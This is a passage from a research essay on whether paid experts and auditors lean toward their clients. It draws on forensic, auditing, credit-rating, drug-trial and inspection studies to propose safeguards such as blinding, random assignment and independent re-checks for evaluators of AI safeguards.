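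Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people in Germany the same ambiguous abuse case, with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100, and the average rating did not differ significantly between clients. Those working for the defence picked out more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. That difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and would not have been significant if the researchers had corrected for testing two main outcomes. More than half the participants were still students, and all the groups rated the allegation as unlikely to be true, which left little room for the defence group to rate it lower.

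Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments that used the same case materials. Sauerland and colleagues created allegiance with letters from the two sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues, using the same letters, did not. The effect appears to be real but to depend on the task and on how strongly people identify with the client. The large figures from Murrie and colleagues shouldn't be applied unchanged to other fields.

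Attempts to remove the bias have been more discouraging. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants fill in a grid showing how each piece of evidence fitted each explanation, but the grid made no significant difference. Sauerland and colleagues told participants in one experiment to consider the information on both sides, and in another gave participants three scenarios to weigh, but neither method worked.

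English and Australian courts rely heavily on reminding experts of their duty to the court. Short tested a reminder based on the equivalent rule in Ontario, and it did not reduce the lean toward the hiring side. But the test involved only 38 students and could reliably detect only a large benefit (a *d* of about 0.83). The students had also read an expert's report that reached the defence's conclusion, so they may simply have believed the expert. The duty could still help in ways the experiment did not measure, for instance by giving an expert grounds to refuse a lawyer's request.

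It is also not yet clear whether having opposing experts testify together, known as "hot-tubbing", makes them less partisan. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera describes three studies of this concurrent testimony, including one on clinical psychologists' own evaluations. The data for the studies had been collected, but the analysis was unfinished.

### Experts who pick a side before anyone hires them

In real trials, the gap between opposing experts can be wider than in the laboratory. Short cites an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues (2008) of 23 sexual violence cases in Texas, in which opposing experts' PCL-R scores differed by *d* = 1.03. Lawyers in those cases had chosen their experts, and the experts had chosen which work to accept.

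Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, studied the second kind of choice. She posted a survey to 962 American forensic psychologists and analysed the answers of 206 who worked in places with the death penalty. Asked whose requests they would accept in a death penalty case, they answered as follows:

| Would accept work from | Number | Average support for the death penalty (1–9) |
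|---|---|---|
| Defence, prosecution and court | 140 | 3.33 |
| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Prosecution only, or prosecution and court | 0 | – |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |

Most evaluators who answered Neal's survey said they would work for any side in a death penalty case. Those who would refuse only the prosecution opposed the death penalty most strongly. Those who would refuse all such work also opposed it more than those who would accept all of it, so the evaluators willing to do the work support the death penalty more than the profession as a whole. Only about a fifth of the people Neal wrote to responded, and she asked what work they would accept but did not examine the opinions they gave in actual cases.

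AI evaluators could sort themselves in the same way. People who think frontier models are very dangerous may prefer to work for a regulator or a campaign group, while those who think the danger is exaggerated may prefer to work for a developer. Hiding the client's name from an expert would not change the views the expert already holds. Choosing experts at random from a broad list would do more to counter this sorting, provided that people with both views had joined the list.

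### Background facts that sway the analyst

Information about a case can also sway an expert even when it is irrelevant to the test. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had declared a match in casework years before. The researchers told them, falsely, that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to The Psychologist, only one examiner still found a match, three saw no match and one could not decide.

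The study is famous, but its sample was tiny. Curley, Munro and colleagues point out in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that it also had no control group. Some examiners might have changed their minds on a second look without hearing any story, and the study cannot show how many. The story was also unusually strong because it practically told the examiners the answer.

Slides published by the National Academies cite a second study in response to the complaint, Dror and Charlton's *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), which used more ordinary background information. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, half of them with a cue such as a suspect's confession. They changed four of 24 decisions (17%) with a cue and two of 24 (8%) without one, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. The two changes made without a cue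 show that examiners sometimes reach different conclusions about the same prints.

A mixture of several people's DNA can be hard to interpret, even though DNA evidence seems objective. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. The original analysts knew that one attacker had agreed to testify against the other suspects, and they concluded that one suspect could not be excluded. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other analysts without this background. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original finding.

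Background knowledge may have swayed the original analysts, but the study doesn't prove it, because nobody gave a comparable group of analysts the story. The 17 analysts who weren't told the story also disagreed among themselves. Curley and colleagues describe a larger exercise in which 108 laboratories interpreted five mock cases and differed significantly, so part of what looks like bias may be ordinary inconsistency. A court can reduce inconsistency by averaging several analysts' results, but the average will still be wrong if the same story has swayed them all.

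Curley and colleagues also report on a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found that many studies of contextual bias were too small, some misused statistical tests, and none explained how it had randomly assigned people to groups. The direction of the results is fairly consistent across different kinds of evidence, but the size of the effects is much less certain.

Digital forensics is the closest parallel to investigating an AI incident. Sunde and Dror (2021) gave 53 examiners the same computer file from an invented case of leaked business secrets, with different hints about the suspect's guilt. Examiners whose hint suggested innocence found fewer traces of evidence. Even those given the same hint differed widely in what they noticed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded, according to Criminal Legal News. Someone reading thousands of pages of an AI agent's logs must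 similarly decide where to look.

### Recording a judgement before learning the background

Hiding irrelevant facts from experts is an old idea. Thompson (2011) quotes an early writer on disputed signatures who thought the examiner should not know what result the client wanted. Sequential unmasking is a modern version that controls the order in which an analyst learns the facts of a case. Krane, one of its inventors, explains that DNA analysts should reach a conclusion about the crime scene sample before looking at the suspect's profile. A later version adds that they should write the conclusion down.

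An AI evaluator could follow the same procedure:

1. A colleague removes the client's name, the developer's own test results and any account of the dispute from the transcripts.
2. The evaluator scores each transcript, and records the score, the reasons and how confident they are.
3. The colleague supplies the remaining facts a few at a time, starting with those the evaluator needs most.
4. The evaluator may change a score, but keeps the old one and writes down which new fact prompted the change.

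The opposing lawyer could then see whether the scores changed after the evaluator learned who was paying. The procedure needs a second person but no change in the law, and an evaluator can use it even when the client's identity will become known later.

Deciding what is irrelevant is difficult. Curley and colleagues note that background information sometimes makes a judgement more accurate. An evaluator has to know whether a model had internet access to tell whether it solved a problem or looked up the answer, but doesn't need to know that the developer faces a $2 billion claim. Curley and colleagues report Thompson's view that the judge or jury, not the analyst, should consider facts about the wider case, because they have to weigh all the evidence together. The evidence for sequential unmasking comes more from studies of the bias than from trials of the remedy, but the procedure takes so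 little effort that weak evidence may be enough to justify it.

### Auditors and their clients

Financial auditors are a closer match for AI evaluators than psychologists are, because auditors judge the company that pays them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors each read five ambiguous accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. No money depended on the answer, and no real company was involved.

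Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tested whether people who favor their own side believe what they say. Participants valued a company that was up for sale, some acting for the buyer and others for the seller. After stating a value publicly, they gave a private estimate, with a reward for accuracy. The private estimates were still biased, which suggests that the participants had convinced themselves rather than knowingly shading the public figure to please their side.

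An evaluator who sincerely believes a biased opinion can sign a statement of truth without lying, so threats of punishment for dishonesty will have little effect. Structured scoring and blinding don't depend on the evaluator noticing the bias. But both experiments used brief, imaginary relationships, and neither measured how much bias remains in a real audit, where colleagues review the work and a mistake can lead to a lawsuit.

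### When an adviser admits to a conflict

Many of the rules for experts and auditors rely on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that it can backfire. Students guessed the value of coins in jars, which they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look gave them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The average results were roughly these:

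| Adviser's pay depends on | Conflict disclosed? | Adviser suggests | Student guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No conflict | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| A high guess | No | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure led the advisers to add another $4. The students discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guessed higher than they would have without the disclosure. The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or they may have expected the discount and raised their figures to make up for it.

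Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on what else the adviser and the audience can do. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when people could also punish a misleading adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict. Many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, and gave better advice. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where professional norms put the client's interests first, apparently because it reminded advisers of those norms.

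Courts have some of these advantages. Judges can punish an expert, the other side can challenge the opinion, and an expert can turn down a contingent fee. Illinois's rule that an audit report must list the auditors' conflicts of interest is closer to the original experiment, because a member of the public who reads that an auditor owns shares in the developer has no good way to judge how far to adjust the conclusion. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator that can reject the auditor.

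### What jurors make of a blinded expert

Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical negligence trial in which each side called a doctor. In some versions, one of the doctors was a blinded expert, who had not known which side was asking for an opinion. Having the blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of winning, which would raise a 30% chance of winning to about 46%. The effect held for either side and did not seem to depend on the judge explaining what blinding was.

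Lawyers would therefore have a practical reason to pay for a blinded opinion. But the doctors read from a script, so the experiment measured how persuasive blinding is, not whether it makes opinions more accurate. The jurors also watched alone and decided without deliberating. If jurors trust the "blinded" label itself, a poorly run scheme in which the expert could easily guess the client might gain the same advantage.

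### What judges and experts report

Surveys of American judges confirm that they see partisanship among experts as a problem but seldom use their main tool against it, which is to appoint an expert themselves. Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts. Only about one in five had ever appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so only once, although 87% thought court-appointed experts would be helpful in at least some cases. Judges said that few cases needed one, and they were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence. Some had trouble finding a neutral expert or arranging payment, or recognised the need too late.

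In a later study for the Center, Krafka and colleagues (2002) compared surveys from 1991 and 1998. In both years, judges complained most often that experts abandoned objectivity and became advocates for the side that hired them. These surveys are decades old and record judges' impressions. A judge who hears two experts disagree can't easily tell whether the experts changed their opinions for the client or the lawyers chose experts who already held those opinions.

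Bond Solon, a British company that trains expert witnesses, surveys them every year. In 2019, about a quarter said that someone instructing them had asked or pressed them to change a report in a way that damaged their impartiality. About four in ten had come across an expert they considered a "hired gun". Answering is voluntary, and experts with a complaint may be more likely to reply. The one-quarter figure covers experts' whole careers, so the share of reports affected could be far lower. It also does not show how many experts gave in.

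Experts are poor at recognizing their own bias. Murrie and Boccaccini sent their participants the scores afterwards and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance. Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. For *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues surveyed more than 400 forensic scientists in 21 countries. Most agreed that bias was a problem in their field, but few thought it affected them, and many believed they could prevent it by willpower. Experts will remember requests to alter a report, so researchers can count those in a survey, but not the opinions that shifted without the expert noticing. For the same reason, asking an AI evaluator in cross-examination "Did your client influence you?" will reveal very little.

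### An experiment for AI evaluators

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly varies the client and measures how AI evaluators' findings change. Kalkar and colleagues worry about conflicts of interest when developers commission and pay for evaluations, but they infer this risk from how the arrangement works.

The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect 60 transcripts of a model responding to requests for attack code, including many borderline ones. Separate engineers would run the code beforehand so that some of the questions had known answers. Professional evaluators, randomly assigned to three groups, would all score the same transcripts. One group would be told that the client was the developer, another that it was a regulator, and the third nothing about the client. The third group would provide the neutral comparison missing from the study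 by Murrie and colleagues.

For each transcript, the evaluators would answer a factual question (does this contain working code?) and a judgement question (how much would it help a moderately skilled attacker, from 0 to 10?). At the end, they would write a short conclusion for a court about the safeguards. If AI evaluators behave like forensic psychologists, the side that hired them should hardly affect the factual answers, should affect the ratings more, and might affect the written conclusions most. Half of each group could record their scores before learning who the client was, which would also test sequential unmasking.

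To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.5) between any two groups, the researchers would need about 64 evaluators per group, or 192 across all three groups. That may be more specialists than they could recruit. They could instead ask each evaluator to score two similar batches, one for each client. If scores on the two batches had a correlation of 0.5, about 34 evaluators would be enough. But someone who works for both clients in the same week is more likely to guess the study's purpose.

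Deception would be a problem in such a small field. Boccaccini doubted that forensic psychologists would ever believe his team again, even in a study without deception. A real developer and a real regulator could avoid the need for deception by jointly commissioning the work, so that the researchers could truthfully name one of them to each evaluator as the client. The researchers could also tell an automated marker who the client was, at almost no cost.

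The results would give courts a first estimate of how much an evaluator's ratings shift with the client's name. They would probably underestimate the effect of a long relationship, because an evaluator who scores transcripts for a few days has no future contracts or access to lose.

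## Records from other industries on client payment and on-site inspectors

The experiments on psychologists and accountants lasted hours or days, and no participant could lose a client. Researchers have studied how years of payment affect inspectors in industries where companies pay for their own inspections. They have also studied inspectors who work on a company's premises. Most of these studies compare groups that may have differed for other reasons, but one is a large randomised experiment on real factories.

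### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards, some of which the Illinois AI law lacks. The Board recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its licence.

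Even so, factories, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

The researchers and the Board took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

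1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and re-measured 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

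Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare each auditor's figures with what was actually coming out of the chimney or the drain:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
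| Soot and dust readings in that range when engineers re-measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some very clean factories, probably because inventing a plausible figure was cheaper than measuring. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

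Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement. For a court, this suggests that the terms on which an evaluator is hired may matter more than its general reputation.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the Board treated extreme violations much more harshly. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than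 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. They have limited evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had just had an unannounced re-check at a factory in the old system also reported more accurately at other factories in that system. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so something else could have caused the changes.

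The parts probably also depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could keep winning work through a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could accept both the flat fee and a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly chosen auditor would still be tempted to make up the numbers. So a lawmaker who adopts only one part can't expect an 80% reduction.

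India has so far included only part of this package in its national rules. Gujarat's Board approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so Board officials can't choose them either. The national rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits that an auditor takes on "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) says the rules do not address the conflict created by how auditors are paid. It adds that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards are vacant, so there may be few officials to act on an honest report.

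The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Fabrication was also routine in that market. An evaluator with a serious scientific reputation would have less room to improve, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how similar reforms would affect AI evaluation.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings changed much less when the payer changed. Investors originally paid for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) didn't do so until July 1974, so for four years issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

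While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, the gap closed. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, as if it had raised one bond in five by a full category. S&P raised ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which is the pattern a conflict of interest would produce.

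Another possible explanation is that issuers share more information with an agency they hire. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switches and argues that issuer-pay contracts improved the flow of private information. Agencies paid by issuers came to predict defaults better and earlier than agencies paid by investors, so some of the higher ratings may have been more accurate. Both explanations could be partly right. The effects of payment and access are also hard to separate in AI evaluation, because a developer that hires an evaluator usually also provides the access.

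Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't guarantee a stricter rating. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors may also prefer a particular rating, for instance when they already own a company's bonds. An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters leaned towards the position of their investor clients, though less so when the company had sophisticated investors watching it. If a fund paid AI evaluators, the people running it would also have preferences, and the evaluators might learn them.

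### Drug companies and their trials

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products and help design them. In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies of how industry funding affects trial results. Industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely as independent ones to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of independent trials favoured a treatment, about 66% of industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded trials were also less likely to find harms, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes. Cochrane's 2017 update covered more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results.

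The main rival explanation is that companies pay for large trials mostly when earlier results look promising, so their trials would succeed more often even if everybody ran them honestly. A review of finished trials cannot easily separate this effect from that of biased methods. The pattern is also uneven, since five of 11 studies on surgery found a link between funding and positive results and six did not.

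Part of the difference came from conclusions that the trial data did not justify. But industry-funded trials scored no worse on Cochrane's general measures of bias risk. A company can run a technically sound trial and still favor its drug by comparing it with a weak alternative. A judge who checks an AI evaluation only for technical errors could miss a similarly biased comparison. Suppose a developer pays for a study of how much its model helps amateurs plan an attack, and the comparison group receives expert coaching in internet search. The model will appear to add little, even if the evaluator does everything else correctly.

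Partial outside funding may reduce bias towards the sponsor, though the evidence is weak. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials with mixed funding. Both figures are probably so high because the paper covered only the most cited trials. Sponsors may also look for partners when a trial is riskier, which could explain some of the difference.

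### Car emissions tests and factory audits

In vehicle emissions testing, the customer usually wants a certificate rather than an accurate reading. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

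Cars near crowded clusters of stations might be in better condition. The researchers could adjust for differences such as a car's age and model, but not for everything an owner does to maintain it. If their interpretation is right, New York's limit on what stations could charge gave them more reason to compete on leniency, because they had less scope to compete on price. In that case, paying AI evaluators a standard fee would have little benefit if developers could still choose among them.

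In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

The factories may have differed here too. One that volunteers to pay for an audit may be better run, and one on its second audit may have fixed the problems found in the first. In Gujarat, engineers went back to measure pollution independently, but nobody did the same for these violations, so the study doesn't show how many the auditors missed.

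In all five fields, inspectors and researchers tend to favour whoever pays or chooses them, but the size of the effect varies widely. Auditors in Gujarat missed most of the factories that broke the soot and dust limit, while S&P's ratings moved by a fraction of a category. One plausible reason is that a biased rating is more likely to be discovered. Investors can see a rating and eventually learn whether the company defaulted, but almost nobody re-measured a factory's smoke before the experiment. A confidential AI evaluation of an unreleased model is closer to the factory audit in this respect, even if the evaluator is conscientious.

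### What inspectors learn on site, and whom they tell

An inspector inside a company can see records, attend meetings and notice things that nobody would put in a report. But the inspector may also come to depend on the company's staff or share their priorities. Aviation, nuclear power and banking provide evidence on both the information gained and the risk of capture, in which the inspector starts to serve the company's interests.

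The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) published its investigation as *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

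The committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012, and described the result as catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

Their position in the company helps to explain why. The FAA once appointed such representatives itself and dealt with them directly. Under the arrangement in force during the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing chose them, and they communicated with the agency through Boeing managers. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say over each appointment and protecting the representatives' direct communication with FAA staff.

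The case does not prove that delegation always makes aircraft less safe, because the same broad approach covered many aircraft with excellent safety records. The FAA delegated work partly because it had too few specialists. Government employees might not have resisted the company either. The committee described other Boeing safety disputes in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, employs resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant in the country and normally moves them to another site after no more than seven years. They can walk through the plant and read its records without arranging a visit, and the owner has no say over their careers.

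Resident inspectors can still overlook a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission's review found that its inspectors had known about warning signs, such as rust and acid deposits clogging filters, but had not recognised what they meant. The Commission's Inspector General also criticised senior officials, who worked at headquarters rather than at the plant, for letting it run several weeks longer before an inspection than staff had first wanted, largely to reduce the cost to its owner.

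Banking provides better evidence that inspections change behaviour. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a natural experiment from 1983, when a regulator of American savings banks moved a regional office from Arkansas to Texas and most of its staff did not go. Examinations became less frequent, and savings banks in the region took more risks than similar institutions elsewhere. The property boom and crash in Texas is an obvious alternative explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche used comparisons with other lenders to try to rule it out, but the effects of a regional crisis are hard to exclude completely.

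*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the leniency of state and federal bank examiners in the United States. Many American banks alternate between the two on a fixed schedule, so both apply the same rules to the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State regulators seemed to care more about the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources, but the study found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of jobs at the banks. Rules against taking such jobs would not have removed this gap.

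Who employs examiners and whom they report to therefore deserve at least as much attention as the time they spend on site. Rotation has a drawback, because a new inspector takes months to learn how a complicated organisation works. Duflo and colleagues make this point about financial auditing, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning the client's business is expensive. Alternating two evaluators, as American bank regulators do, would preserve more knowledge than replacing everybody at once. It would also let a court compare what each found at the same developer.

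### A common fund for AI evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want frontier developers to pay into a shared fund that would select and pay their evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its annual capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be $10 million on spending of $20 billion, or $50 million on $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the initial money.

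The fund would also set minimum qualifications for evaluators and move them to another developer after a fixed period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. The proposal predates the more detailed one by Kalkar and colleagues, in which an arbiter settles disputes over access.

The smaller contribution under the formula would pay for up to ten audits based on months of direct evidence, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $1 million or more each. The fee would grow with the industry without being renegotiated each year. But developers would have to agree to join, and one that disliked its evaluators could threaten to leave. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, around 30% of the factories failed to submit one in each year of the experiment.

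The proposal does not explain how the fund would match evaluators to developers or who would re-check the evaluators' work. The Gujarat reform included both steps. If the fund's staff chose evaluators case by case, their influence over the choice would replace the developer's.

A shortage of evaluators is the most immediate practical objection. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all qualified to do roughly the same job. An AI fund might find only three teams able to test a model for biological risks, one of which already works for the developer. Choosing randomly between the other two would still stop the developer from picking the more lenient one, but it would do little if both used the same methods. The fund could pick a team at random for each part of an evaluation, so that a small biology team would not also have to examine the company's security.

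Allocation could also be too slow. Evaluators sometimes get only days with a model before its release, and a committee that meets once a month would miss the whole period. The fund could avoid this by making the draw in advance and telling each developer in January which evaluators would cover its models that year. The developer and evaluators could then sign confidentiality agreements and arrange access before any model was ready. But the developer would also have months to win the evaluators' favor, which is a reason to assign later re-checks to a team it does not know about.

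Political control is harder to prevent. Whoever runs the fund could withhold work from a critical evaluator without asking it to change a report. A government might do this to protect a national champion, and a board dominated by people worried about AI might favour evaluators who report alarming results. Writing the contribution formula into law would make it harder to cut the fund's budget in retaliation. Software like Gujarat's, which draws names and publishes each draw, would limit favouritism in individual cases. Neither would stop a hostile board from changing who qualifies for the list, so the board should have to publish its reasons for removing an evaluator, and the evaluator should have a right to appeal.

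### What could replace the smokestack reading

The Gujarat reforms worked partly because an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. Most questions about AI safeguards have no equivalent measurement. Two competent teams may attack a model in different ways and disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. The developer may also have changed the model before the second team tests it.

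Random assignment and payment from a central fund do not require an agreed measurement, so they should transfer to AI fairly well. The lesson about price also applies to AI, so a judge who sees an audit priced far below the cost of the work it describes should ask for timesheets and test logs.

Re-checks carry over from other industries to AI best when the first evaluator reports a weakness. If it finds a jailbreak, a second team can run the same prompts on the same version and count how often they work. This requires the developer to keep an unchanged copy of the model. A report that nobody broke the safeguards is harder to check, because a second team that also fails may have missed the same weakness. Most of the re-checking budget should go to these reports, and the second team should use different methods from the first.

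Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team finds 10 working jailbreaks and the second finds 8, including 4 of the first team's 10. If the second team also found 40% of all the jailbreaks that exist, there are about 8 / 0.4 = 20. The teams have found 14 different ones between them, so about 6 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For jailbreaks, it will usually give too low a figure, because both teams tend to find the easy ones first. The teams must also agree on when two attacks count as the same.

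If the first team keeps its list secret, a regulator could also use the calculation to test the second evaluator. The regulator would give it the same model and see how many of the 10 known weaknesses appear in its report. An evaluator that reported only one might be dishonest or bad at the work, and either would be a reason to give its clean reports less weight. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version of this idea by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They did not need it in Gujarat because they could measure the pollution directly.

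The accuracy bonus is the part of the Gujarat scheme least suited to AI. It rewarded auditors for agreeing with the engineers, whose readings the researchers treated as the truth. An AI evaluator paid for agreeing with a second team would lose money by finding a jailbreak that team had missed, so it would have a reason to stick to conventional tests. Paying a flat fee and withholding future assignments from evaluators who repeatedly miss or hide known weaknesses would reduce that risk.

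## Reviews of overstated testimony and of AI test reports

Engineers in Gujarat caught false readings by measuring the same chimneys again. Repeating a measurement does not catch an expert who measures correctly but overstates what the result shows. Finding such overstatement requires comparing the expert's claims with the evidence behind them. The largest reviews of this kind come from American forensic science, and the best known concerns hair evidence.

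### The FBI's review of hair testimony

Before the FBI began routine DNA testing of hair around 2000, its examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. If the hairs looked alike, the suspect might have been the source. Nobody could say how likely that was, because nobody knew how many other people had hair with the same features.

The FBI began to review its old cases in 2012, after the exoneration of three men whom its examiners had helped to convict. It worked with the Justice Department, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, set out the three kinds of statement that the four organisations agreed went beyond the science:

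- stating or implying that the hair came from one person and nobody else;
- giving a probability, or calling the resemblance rare, without valid statistics;
- using the number of hairs the examiner had compared over a career as proof that the match was reliable.

The joint announcement, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), covers 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution. The FBI found erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). Twenty-six of its 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. At least 35 of the defendants received the death penalty, and the FBI found errors in 33 of those cases. By 2018, the FBI had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%).

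The problem was known by 1985, when the forensic scientist Peter DeForest complained that experts would write in their reports only that hairs "could have" shared a source, then testify that they had examined thousands of hairs and never seen two people's match. A committee proposed standard wording at an FBI symposium that year, but the FBI did not adopt it, and some of the proposed phrases would break today's rules. Hair examiners had no written standards for explaining results in court until 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

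### What a review of testimony can prove

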